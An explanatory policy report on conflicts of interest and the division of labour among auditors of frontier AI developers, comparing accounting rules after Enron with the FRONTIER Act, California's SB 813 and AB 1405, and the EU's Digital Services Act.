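1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, the auditor should be a public body or one that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access. A large volume of audits with little sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose characteristics fit the answers.

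For AI, Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies directly involved in the most sensitive model tests, particularly those that need access to a model's internal workings or could reveal how to build a weapon. A private market under public supervision could handle audits of governance and security, along with standard tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

They also say that an auditor hoping to be reappointed tends to be lenient if the audited company makes the choice, but has a reason to do good work if a public body does. Public appointment of private auditors could therefore keep some of the flexibility of a market while encouraging good work rather than leniency. They caution, however, that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest of their own, for example from consulting work.

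The comparison is descriptive, since nine cases cannot establish what causes a regime to take a particular form. The authors also did not measure which regimes worked. They assume that a regime is effective when its type of auditor fits the industry's conditions, so their results help explain where governments have done the auditing themselves but are weaker evidence that governments were right to do it.

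Staffing may be the largest practical obstacle to a public auditor. Stein and colleagues estimated that one in a jurisdiction such as the United States could need hundreds of employees. They based this estimate, which they call rough, on regulators in comparable industries and an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products directly, technical specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams. A public auditor of AI would have to compete with the companies it examined for many of its specialists.

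## Financial, personal and business ties an auditor may not have

Even if an agency assigns auditors at random, an auditor could own shares in the developer, hope for a job there, or have helped write the safety framework it is judging. Accountants have had rules against such ties for decades, and most of the rules proposed for AI auditors resemble theirs. Several of the strictest rules for accountants followed the collapse of Enron in 2001.

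### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, a few weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over four years. It had kept losses and debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships that it treated as separate businesses. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had audited Enron for 16 years and approved the accounts.

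In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Andersen had also taken over a large part of Enron's internal audit, so it was relying on checks that its own people had carried out. Enron's chief accounting officer and many of its staff had come from Andersen. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterwards, at Enron's request, Andersen stopped one of its accounting specialists, who had objected to Enron's methods, from advising on the account.

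In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after the firm's staff destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its employees.

Several ties to Enron influenced its auditor at once, so a rule against any one of them would have left the others in place. The case doesn't show how much the consulting mattered, because the audit fee of $25 million a year was already a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

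Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, then added the Act's requirements to Rule 2-01, its existing rule on auditors' independence. The European Union's rules for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers are mostly in Regulation 537/2014, with some in a separate directive.

### Shares in the client

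An auditor that owns shares in a developer loses money if its report lowers the share price. Rule 2-01 therefore bans direct investments of any size by the audit firm, the people on the audit and their immediate families. It bans indirect investments, such as those held through a fund, only if they are material.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, forbids a large developer from retaining a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The rule needs to work in both directions because a developer could buy a stake in a young auditing company and then hire it. But the bill does not define "financial interest". A broad reading could exclude a firm whose pension scheme owns an index fund containing Google's parent company. On a narrow reading, the ban covers only the audit firm's own holdings, and its staff may own shares in the developer. The bill gives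 the narrow reading some support by requiring the audit report to describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. That requirement would have little purpose if every such conflict disqualified the auditor.

A simple ban on owning shares in the developer is easy to get around. An auditor can buy the shares after signing the report, or own part of another company whose value depends on the developer, such as a major investor in it. Shares in a rival bias the auditor against the developer. Someone who left OpenAI with OpenAI shares might gain from a harsh report on Anthropic, and the FRONTIER Act's rule for compliance auditors would not stop that person from working on an audit of Anthropic.

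California's AB 1405 is more general. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from engagements where they have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence or objectivity. This could cover shares in a rival of the audited company. But the auditor applies the test first, and may honestly believe its own ties are harmless. The rule also starts late. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may examine the controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes audits against safety frameworks, because California already requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

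### Contingent fees

A contingent fee pays the auditor for a particular answer, and nearly every set of rules forbids it. The SEC and the EU ban it for company accounts, and the FRONTIER Act would ban it for compliance audits. California's SB 813 lets state-designated independent verification organizations accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company they assess, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 has no separate ban, although a contingent fee would probably fail its general test.

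These bans do not address the prospect of repeat work. A developer can also make the fee payable only when it "accepts" the report, or agree to a flat fee so generous that the auditor would be reluctant to lose it. SB 813's reference to market rates addresses the last of these, but the market rate will be hard to determine while only a few bodies do this work and their contracts are confidential.

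### Too much income from one client

An auditor that gets half its income from one developer may not survive losing that client. Under Regulation 537/2014, an auditor that has received more than 15% of its total fees from one client in each of the past three years must tell the client's audit committee and discuss with it how to protect the auditor's independence. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for two more years at most. Rule 2-01 sets no percentage threshold for fees from one client.

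Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid material dependence on any single client. They mention benchmarks of 10% and 15% from other fields, but doubt that either would suit AI because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose a specialist firm worked only for the six companies that signed the White House Accord and earned the same from each. Each client would account for 16.7% of its fees, which exceeds even the 15% benchmark. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15%, and eleven to get below 10%.

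A firm could also meet the limit by taking on other work. If one audit brings in $1 million, the firm needs about $5.7 million of other income to keep that client at 15% of its total income. A large accounting firm earns this easily, but a small safety organisation might have to take on a lot of unrelated work.

A firm-wide limit on fees from one client can also miss the pressure on individual auditors. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of around $9 billion, but Enron was far more important to the Houston office and the partner in charge of the audit. A limit for each office or lead auditor would have reflected that pressure better.

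### Consulting for the same client

An auditor that also consults for its client has two conflicts of interest. It may lose the extra income if it annoys the client, and it may have to judge work that it did or advised on, which is called self-review.

Sarbanes-Oxley bars a company's auditor from providing certain other services, including keeping the company's books, designing its financial computer systems and running its internal audit. Regulation 537/2014 bans similar services and also limits the fees for permitted ones. After three consecutive years of such work, these fees may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those years. With an average audit fee of $25 million, the limit would be $17.5 million, below the $27 million Andersen received from Enron for non-audit work.

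In AI, self-review could arise when an organisation helps a developer write its safety framework or build a test and later audits the result. AB 1405 prohibits auditors from evaluating their own work, including any system, process, control or assessment that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule for compliance auditors. It also does not prohibit them from selling consulting services to the developer they audit, unless a regulator or court decides that a consulting contract is a "financial interest".

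The bill also creates a mild form of self-review for independent verification organizations. The organization recommends corrective actions to a very large developer, which has 14 days to describe its response. The organization then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. If its original advice was poor and the developer followed it faithfully, the organization has a reason to call the response adequate. Financial auditors also recommend improvements, and forbidding them to suggest fixes would be strange. The conflict is much more serious when the same body is paid to make the fixes.

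The usual way around a consulting ban is to wait until the audit is over. If the ban covers only the period of the audit, an auditor can sign a lenient report in March and win a consulting contract from the same company in April.

### Job offers and waiting periods

An auditor who wants to work for the developer has a reason to please its managers, and one who recently worked there may have to judge decisions they took part in or people they worked with.

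After Enron, Congress barred a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or a similar officer had worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. The EU requires a senior audit partner to wait two years before taking a key management post at a listed company they audited. These rules mostly cover senior posts, but a frontier developer might reward an evaluator with a well-paid research job that has no management duties.

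AB 1405 also covers junior staff, but for a shorter time. Nobody may seek, discuss or accept a job with the client while working on its audit. Earlier versions, which CalMatters also reproduces, would have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that rule. An evaluator can therefore accept a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. If both sides know that the developer often hires its evaluators, the evaluator may expect an offer without having discussed one during the audit.

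AB 1405 restricts people who move from a developer to an auditor. An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, in the past 12 months, the developer employed them in a job with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. Legislators narrowed this rule as well. Earlier versions covered anyone the developer had employed in that period, whatever the job.

Suppose a researcher designed a developer's tests for biological risks 18 months ago and then joined an audit firm. The 12-month rule would let the researcher audit those tests. The ban on self-review might not prevent this either, because the researcher designed them as the developer's employee, without the audit firm's involvement. Rule 2-01 is stricter because it bars a client's former employees from taking part in audits of any period when they worked there. A similar rule for AI could bar people who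 designed a safety framework or test from judging it for as long as the developer used it.

### Rotation of staff or firm

Auditors who return to the same client year after year can grow friendly with its staff and reluctant to report faults they missed earlier. Under Rule 2-01, the lead audit partner must leave a client after five years and stay away for another five. In the EU, key partners must leave after seven years and the whole firm must normally leave after ten, although member states may allow longer in some cases. The ten-year limit would have required Enron to replace Andersen several years before Enron collapsed.

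An audit firm can comply with a partner-rotation rule by replacing only the partner, even though the rest of the team may be as close to the client as the partner was. If the whole firm has to leave, the new firm can hire the old team. In Gujarat, a three-year limit on audit firms did not prevent false readings, so rotation is not enough when the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

None of the American measures on AI requires rotation, and this may be sensible for now. A new team needs months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models, and for some kinds of risk only two or three organisations may be able to take over. Rotating the person who signs the opinion would be easier than rotating the organisation.

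### Disclosure

Disclosure leaves a conflict in place and lets readers decide how much to discount the auditor's opinion. The FRONTIER Act would require a compliance auditor to report its staff's conflicts and how it manages conflicts. Under SB 813, a designated organisation must report each year to the state and the legislature any funding changes that bear on its independence. AB 1405 does not require the public registry or the audit report to list an auditor's ties. This weakens the bill's general test, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the auditor applied it properly.

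Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. They write that even the identity of an outside evaluator sometimes remains secret.

The Enron case is a warning against relying on disclosure alone. Enron published Andersen's audit and non-audit fees in a statement to shareholders in 2001, but this did not prevent the company's collapse months later. Auditors can also disclose in terms too general to be useful. For example, "Some staff hold interests in technology companies" is true of almost any large firm, and a reader can't tell from it whether the person who judged the developer's tests holds such an interest.

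### Audits of large online platforms

Similar rules already apply to some AI developers, though for a different part of their business. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the company has properly assessed and reduced risks such as the spread of illegal content.

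Under Article 37, the auditor must be independent and free of conflicts of interest. It may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may still sell the platform unrelated services. Article 37 also bans fees that depend on the audit's result, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one platform, and requires the audit report to include a declaration of interests.

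The first reports appeared in late 2024. EY audited the services of Google and Meta, whose company accounts it also audits. KPMG audited TikTok, the consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a much smaller specialist, audited Wikipedia. Large professional firms did much of the work, as one might expect under rules that favor large firms with long auditing records.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford warned in 2021, while the law was still a draft, that auditors could be captured by the few very large platforms that would hire them. Article 37 addresses only part of that risk, since the platform still chooses and pays the auditor. Critics of the first reports also objected that auditors often relied on definitions and benchmarks supplied by the platforms. Rules on conflicts of interest cannot solve that problem, because even an auditor with no ties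 to a company will produce a weak report if the company decides what counts as a pass. This applies to AI developers too, since they write their own safety frameworks.

### How the AI rules compare

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for evaluations of frontier AI that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards in the field and report that independence requirements feature prominently in it. They confirm its rules on payment and disclosure, but its other details are unconfirmed. Any limits on auditors' ties in Illinois' SB 315 are also unconfirmed. In the table, "absent" means that a text has no specific rule, though a general ban on conflicts of interest may still apply.

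| Rule | Company accounts (US and EU) | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | AEF-1 | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the client | Ban | Absent | Ban on financial interests in either direction | Absent | Ban if likely to impair independence | Unconfirmed | Ban on direct holdings for lead auditors; disclosure for others |
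| Contingent fees | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban; market-rate payment allowed | Absent | Ban | Ban |
| Share of income from one client | EU: review above 15%; US: no figure | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Disclosure of financial dependence | Avoid material dependence; no figure |
| Consulting or self-review | Ban on listed services; EU fee limit | Ban on related services for 12 months before and after | Absent | Absent | Ban on auditing own work | Unconfirmed | Strict separation |
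| Joining the client | Wait of one year (US) or two (EU) for certain posts | Absent | Absent | Absent | Ban during the audit only | Unconfirmed | Waiting period; no length |
| Coming from the client | US: no audit of periods worked there | Absent | Absent | Absent | 12 months, if involved in the subject | Unconfirmed | Waiting period, or a narrow role |
| Rotation | Partners (US); partners and firms (EU) | Firm, after ten years | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unconfirmed | Absent |
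| Disclosure of ties | Fees published (US) | Declaration of interests | Staff conflicts in the report | Yearly report on funding changes | Absent | Required | Required, with public registers |

SB 813 looks weak in this comparison partly because it leaves the details to a state agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to write them. It does require the agency to consider whether an organisation has any operational or management dependence on the company it assesses, and whether it reaches its conclusions free from that company's control. GovBuddy also shows that the agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers will know a lot that the agency doesn't, but their employers have an interest in how strict the criteria are.

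The FRONTIER Act similarly leaves much of the detail for independent verification organizations to regulation. Its standard for them is broader than the one for compliance auditors, because they must show independence from the AI industry as a whole. They would have to report their sources of funding and revenue and check the independence of their own staff and leaders, and they could lose their licences if a material change compromised that independence. The same duties would apply to their subcontractors. It is hard to see how an organisation paid mainly by AI developers could be fully independent of the industry, so much depends on what the regulations accept as "adequate".

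AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. California will therefore have one set of rules for accounting firms and another for specialist evaluators, even when both do the same work.

### Ties that the rules reach poorly

Accountants' rules are based on the assumption that an auditor mainly wants money, but an AI evaluator may care more about access to the next model. A legal right to access would help. The FRONTIER Act gives a compliance auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, so the developer could no longer grant or withhold these as a favour during the audit. The developer could still hire a different auditor the next year, though, and the right would not extend to researchers who had not been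 hired as auditors.

METR goes to great lengths to avoid such ties. It takes no money from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations, from donors including The Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies.

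METR does accept "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small units of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of their models, so free tokens are worth money, but a limit on fees would not count them. Suppose an evaluator has a yearly budget of $5 million and also uses $2 million worth of free tokens from one developer. It receives no income from that developer but gets 29% of its total resources from it, almost twice the EU's 15% threshold. An easy way to improve any of these rules would be to count free computing as income, at the price an ordinary customer would pay. Evaluators could also buy their tokens, if donors were willing to pay for them.

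Donations from developers' employees are harder to judge. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies. At the time, METR excluded donations from senior decision-makers and limited employee donations to less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction.

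A developer's employee may donate to an evaluator because they think their employer is careless, and such a donation could make the evaluator tougher. But employees often own shares, and a group of them could become a large source of funds and then stop giving after a damaging report. Outsiders can't tell these donors apart, so METR's present rule seems safer for a body that examines developers.

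AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, takes the opposite approach. At its launch in January, it had raised $7.5 million towards its $13 million goal, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies, which Brundage presented as a sign that insiders want more accountability. As long as AVERI conducts no audits, these gifts cannot influence an opinion on a particular developer. They could still affect the standards AVERI helps to write, and that influence might matter more in the long run because every auditor would apply those standards.

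Intellectual ties are subtler. METR developed an early approach in which developers would strengthen their safeguards as tests showed their models becoming more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. If METR assessed whether such a policy was adequate, it would partly be judging its own idea. AB 1405 would probably allow this, since its ban covers work that an auditor did for the client. A wider ban might do more harm than good, because almost anyone who has thought seriously about frontier safety has publicly argued for some approach to it. It would be better to add an assessor known to disagree with the approach.

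### Whether strict rules would leave enough auditors

The main objection to strict rules is that they would exclude most of the people who can do the work, many of whom own shares in developers. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. A complete ban on owning shares could leave audits to people without ties who know little about where to look for problems.

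Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which the lead auditor, who answers for the whole audit, could not directly own shares in the developer and would have to disclose any indirect conflicts. Other people on the audit could own shares but would have to disclose them. If a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, someone who recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, but not lead the audit. The auditor would have to justify any departure from normal practice and disclose it prominently.

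They acknowledge that a lead auditor could serve as a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They don't consider this a decisive objection, because it could happen under any rules. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which research on financial audits has linked to better results. A signature gives the lead auditor a personal reason to check the work, but the lead auditor may still lack the knowledge to do so. If the only biologist on an audit owns shares in the developer and reports that a model offers little help with weapons, a lead auditor trained in accounting or law may have no good way to challenge the finding.

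The possible loss on the shares may be large compared with the fee. Suppose the biologist earns $40,000 for the work and owns $3 million of the developer's shares. A finding that reduced the company's value by 2% would cost the biologist $60,000, more than the fee. The compromise would be safer if a second expert who owns no shares repeated the decisive test or reviewed the raw results. The second expert would need much less time than the first.

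The shortage may also ease if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, as Kahn reported they were preparing to do, because former employees should eventually be able to sell theirs and qualify as lead auditors. Listing would also put the companies' shares into many pension and index funds, so the rules would need a clear exception for small indirect holdings, as Rule 2-01 already has. An exemption for people who cannot sell their shares makes sense today, but it should have an expiry date, because firms that rely on it will have little reason to ask for its removal.

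## Whether compliance, safety and financial audits should go to separate auditors

A frontier developer may soon need outside opinions on compliance, adequacy, its models' abilities and, if it sells shares to the public, its accounts. One firm could do all of this work, or a different body could do each part. The sponsors of the main bill in Congress have already changed their minds once about how to divide the work.

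### Four ways to divide the work

Under the simplest design, one auditor conducts the compliance, safety and financial audits. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act came close to this. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on 4 June 2026, according to Saxena. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would have verified every six months that a large developer complied with the law and that its safeguards were adequate.

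Another design gives each question to a different body. The EU's Code of Practice partly follows this design. According to *AI Audits*, a memo comparing European and American rules, the Code calls for independent evaluations of a model and separate independent reviews of security. The developer puts the available results into a single Model Report or explains why it has none. This keeps the evidence in one place but leaves the developer to assemble it.

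Two auditors can also answer the same question. In a joint audit, which France requires for many company accounts, two firms share the work and sign one opinion. Two firms could instead each do the whole audit and sign separate opinions, which would cost more but make each firm a real check on the other.

Finally, a lead auditor can bring in specialists and answer for the whole opinion. The FRONTIER Act allows an IVO to subcontract parts of its assessment to organisations with special expertise, but the IVO remains fully responsible for the report. *AI Audits* also recommends a hybrid team.

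### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July divided the June draft's single mandate in two. Their announcement, on Capitol Releases, describes seven weeks of feedback that they used partly to "sharpen its auditing and reporting provisions". The U.S. House of Representatives text gives the two audits quite different rules:

| | Compliance audit, section 4(c) | IVO assessment, section 5 |
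|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Main question | Did the developer substantially comply with its own framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Timing | Once a year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Federal licence for the auditor | No | Yes |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, simultaneously |
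| Duty to describe limits on access | None stated | Yes |

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the compliance auditor's job as "merely to certify compliance". This slightly understates the job, because the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to enforce it. An auditor could therefore report that a developer followed every rule this year but has no reliable way to keep doing so.

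*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts roughly five companies in the top tier. They would need both audits, and their frameworks must also describe how they use a third party to assess the risk that a model will cross a danger threshold and whether the safeguards work. A developer could hire a separate evaluator for that assessment, and a listed company would also have a financial auditor, bringing the total to four outside bodies.

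The two audits may overlap, because the bill does not clearly require or rule out a finding by the IVO on whether the developer followed its framework. Within 30 days of receiving the IVO's report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's "determination regarding the developer's conformance" with its framework. But the bill's list of what the IVO must report covers adequacy, deficiencies and corrective actions, with no separate finding on conformance. The Under Secretary could fix this through regulations, which may add to the contents of the IVO's report. If IVOs do make the finding, two bodies will rule on conformance.

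Nothing in sections 4 to 6 stops one body from holding both roles. A court would probably not read the ban on financial interests between a developer and its compliance auditor as excluding an IVO that already has a paid contract with the developer. If an ordinary contract for audit work were a financial interest, every compliance auditor's own contract would disqualify it. The Under Secretary could still forbid the combination in the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, which are due within 180 days of enactment.

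If the rules allow it, the timetable makes it fairly likely that one firm will serve as both compliance auditor and IVO. Developers that are already large must have their first compliance audit within a year of enactment. They do not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses one with room for a new client. A compliance auditor that later obtained a licence would already know the developer's systems, which would make it an obvious candidate to be the developer's IVO.

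### When the two bodies disagree

In this invented example, a framework requires tests for biological risks before every "major release". The developer skips the tests for an upgrade it considers minor. The compliance auditor accepts this in March and reports substantial compliance. In June the IVO decides the upgrade was major and reports a breach. Neither was necessarily careless, because the framework never defined "major".

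The bill has no procedure for settling the disagreement. The Attorney General could sue, since the bill requires developers to comply with their frameworks and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. Neither opinion would bind the court, but the developer would submit the compliance auditor's opinion in its defence. The IVO's express power to refer violations to the Attorney General covers section 5, but the duty to follow the framework is in section 4. The IVO's finding would still reach the government through the reports.

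The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and could presumably ask for a different IVO to do it. This is the closest the bill comes to providing a way to resolve disagreements between auditors. The bill includes no matching power to order a second compliance audit.

In most disagreements, the IVO will probably be the stricter auditor. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives it a reason to report doubtful cases. The compliance auditor needs no licence and may hope for another contract next year, so it has a reason to let them pass. But the developer also chooses and pays the IVO, which will reduce this difference.

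European law on company accounts requires joint auditors to try to agree on one opinion. If they can't, each gives its own in a separate paragraph of the report and states the reason for the disagreement. Congress could similarly require the two bodies under the FRONTIER Act to read each other's reports and explain any difference over conformance. This would cost little and would stop the developer from publicising only the favourable opinion.

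It would also help if compliance auditors reported rules that are too vague to check. *AI Audits* describes HB 3506, a 2025 Illinois bill that would have required the yearly auditor to identify any part of a developer's safety protocol that was too unclear to show whether the developer had complied. In the example, the compliance auditor would have reported in March that "major" had no definition. The IVO could then have recommended one, and the revised framework would have become the standard for the next compliance audit.

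The federal division may change again. Trahan's outline of 19 November would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Without the full text, it is unclear whether the compliance audit would remain a separate job. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its frontier AI safeguards, starting in 2028.

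### What a compliance review involves

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the most direct study of this kind of audit, *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. It expects reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. It also expects them to create security risks, add costs and possibly damage the company's reputation, though practices from other industries could reduce these problems. A company planning a review has to answer six questions:

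1. Who conducts the review?
2. What information does the reviewer consider?
3. How does the reviewer assess compliance?
4. What does anyone disclose publicly?
5. How do the findings affect decisions to develop or release models?
6. When does the review take place?

For each question, the paper suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a company could start with a small review and expand it.

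How well compliance can be separated from adequacy depends largely on how precise the developer's framework is. If a framework promises a named test on every model above a stated size, a reviewer can look for the results. If it promises "suitable" tests, checking only that some tests took place would give little assurance, and deciding whether they were suitable would be an adequacy assessment. Dividing these jobs therefore works best with precise frameworks. A developer can make the compliance audit easy to pass by writing a vague framework, which is a good reason for the adequacy assessor to examine the wording.

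A yearly compliance audit might also find a skipped test only after customers had been using the model for months. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so each yearly audit would cover about three releases.

### Internal audit

An internal audit team examines a company's governance, risk management and controls. It reports directly to the board so that managers can't simply suppress findings about their own work. The White House Accord also calls for an internal team, and the EU's Code requires a developer to make someone responsible for assurance about how it manages severe risks, with the results going to the board or its equivalent.

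Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Audits of a model examine its dangerous abilities and safeguards. They give the most direct evidence but need scarce specialists, and their results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems cover areas such as access controls, logs and the protection of model weights. Ordinary security auditors already have many of the skills needed for this work. Audits of governance examine who can approve or stop a release, and their results last longest. Gomez and colleagues argue that combining the levels gives the most durable assurance, because one level can reveal or make up for a weakness in another.

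An internal team can combine the three audits more easily because it can follow a decision from a test result to a release meeting without negotiating access each time. It can also examine models that staff use internally before release, which outside checks mostly miss, according to Gomez and colleagues. But outsiders have less reason to trust a team on the developer's payroll. Internal audit is therefore better used to supply evidence to outside auditors than to replace any of them, and they should repeat a sample of its work before relying on it.

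The developer can employ the whole internal audit team, outsource the work to a firm, or appoint its own chief audit executive and bring in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the third option because it lets the developer give different people different levels of access. Outsourcing is risky if the firm is also the compliance auditor, because it would then rely on its own staff's checks, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

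### The case for separate auditors

Separate auditors are less likely to have to review their own work. Suppose an adequacy assessor recommends a procedure for approving releases, and staff later ignore the procedure as unworkable. A separate compliance auditor could report the failure without embarrassment, because it did not recommend the procedure.

The audits also need different skills. Someone good at tracing an approval through company records may be unable to judge whether a model could help build a weapon. This is a good argument for using specialists but a weaker one for separate audit opinions, since a lead auditor can hire the same specialists.

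Using separate auditors makes it harder for a developer to influence the whole result. The developer would have to win over each of them, and an auditor with only one mandate has less money at stake if it loses the client. However, separate auditors may still all want to keep the industry's goodwill, especially if they depend on the same five companies.

The last argument is that a second auditor may catch what the first one missed. Suppose one auditor has a 60% chance of noticing a serious breach. If two equally good auditors work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 84%. But this gain can disappear if each is less careful because the other is there. If each auditor's chance falls to 35%, the chance that at least one notices the breach is 58%, slightly lower than with one careful auditor.

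A second opinion is also useful only if somebody acts on the more worrying of the two. If one clean opinion were enough to satisfy the regulator, the developer would face consequences only if both careful auditors noticed the breach, which has a 36% chance of happening. A second auditor could therefore make the system weaker if there is no rule for handling disagreements.

### The case against

Cost, the most obvious objection to separate auditors, is a weak one for the biggest companies. A very large developer has, by definition, spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Three extra audits at $2 million each would add 0.06% to that. For a company that only just qualified as large, they would add 0.6%. Experts would be harder to find than money, because several audit teams would compete for the same few biologists and security specialists. Each additional team with access to secrets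 could also leak them.

Gaps between auditors are a more serious problem. Regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1991 after a vast fraud. For years, Price Waterhouse had audited its Cayman Islands business, while Ernst & Whinney audited its holding company and Luxembourg bank. Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown concluded in their 1992 report, *The BCCI Affair*, that this division helped the bank hide its frauds, because neither firm had the right to audit everything. Moving to a single auditor did not solve the problem quickly, since the bank stayed open for four years after Price Waterhouse took over the whole audit in 1987.

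A similar gap could arise at an AI developer. An evaluator might test a model with its safety filter on and report good results, and the compliance auditor might then confirm that the required test took place. Neither would check whether a business customer can switch the filter off, because the evaluator's contract covers only the model and the auditor's covers only the paperwork. Someone has to be responsible for identifying what the mandates leave out.

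Auditors who divide the work also rely on one another, sometimes too much. Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, collapsed in 2003 after Bank of America revealed that an account said to hold €3.95 billion did not exist. The account supposedly belonged to a Cayman Islands subsidiary that Grant Thornton audited, and Deloitte, which audited the whole group, had relied on Grant Thornton's work. A lead auditor who signs for specialists runs the same risk, but it is clear who is responsible for checking the work.

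Finally, a developer can play separate auditors off against one another. It can tell the compliance auditor that the IVO has already accepted its reading of a rule, or give each auditor a different explanation for the same missing test. It can also praise the more lenient auditor and complain that the stricter one departs from usual practice. These tactics are difficult if the auditors talk to each other, but confidentiality terms may prevent them from doing so.

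### Accounts and internal controls in the United States

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a company's auditor from selling it many consulting services. But it requires the auditor of most larger listed companies to report on their internal controls over financial reporting in the same engagement as the audit of their accounts. Each job helps with the other, since an error in the accounts suggests that a control failed, and the auditor can test figures more thoroughly where a control is weak.

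There is fairly good evidence that an outside check on controls is useful. Bedard and Graham (2011) examined audit firms' records of control problems at companies with revenues of up to $1 billion. Auditors, rather than the companies themselves, had found about three quarters of the unfixed problems. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) studied smaller companies that are exempt from the outside check. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014 but cost them $719 million in future earnings because weaknesses went unfixed.

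The check still misses many weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2012) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only about a third had acknowledged the weakness at the time. Companies were also less likely to report an existing weakness if they paid their auditor more for other services.

None of these studies shows that a combined audit is better than two separate ones, because the law leaves no group of large companies with separate audits to compare against. They give some support to the FRONTIER Act's use of one compliance auditor to examine both the developer's conduct and its internal controls, because a skipped safety test is related to a weak approval process in much the same way as a false figure is to a weak accounting control. The studies offer less guidance on adequacy, because judging it is more like judging whether a company is run prudently,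 which an auditor doesn't have to do to call its accounts accurate.

### Other services for the same client

An auditor that also consults for the company it audits has more income to lose, but it also learns how the company works, which can improve the audit. Accounting researchers have found some evidence for both effects.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) examined the fees that more than 3,000 American companies disclosed in 2001. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to narrowly meet or beat profit forecasts. They also had larger unexplained accruals, meaning non-cash parts of reported profit that the company's ordinary business doesn't explain. Both can be signs of manipulation. But Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) studied similar data, adjusted for the companies' performance, and found no systematic evidence that the services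 had compromised the auditors.

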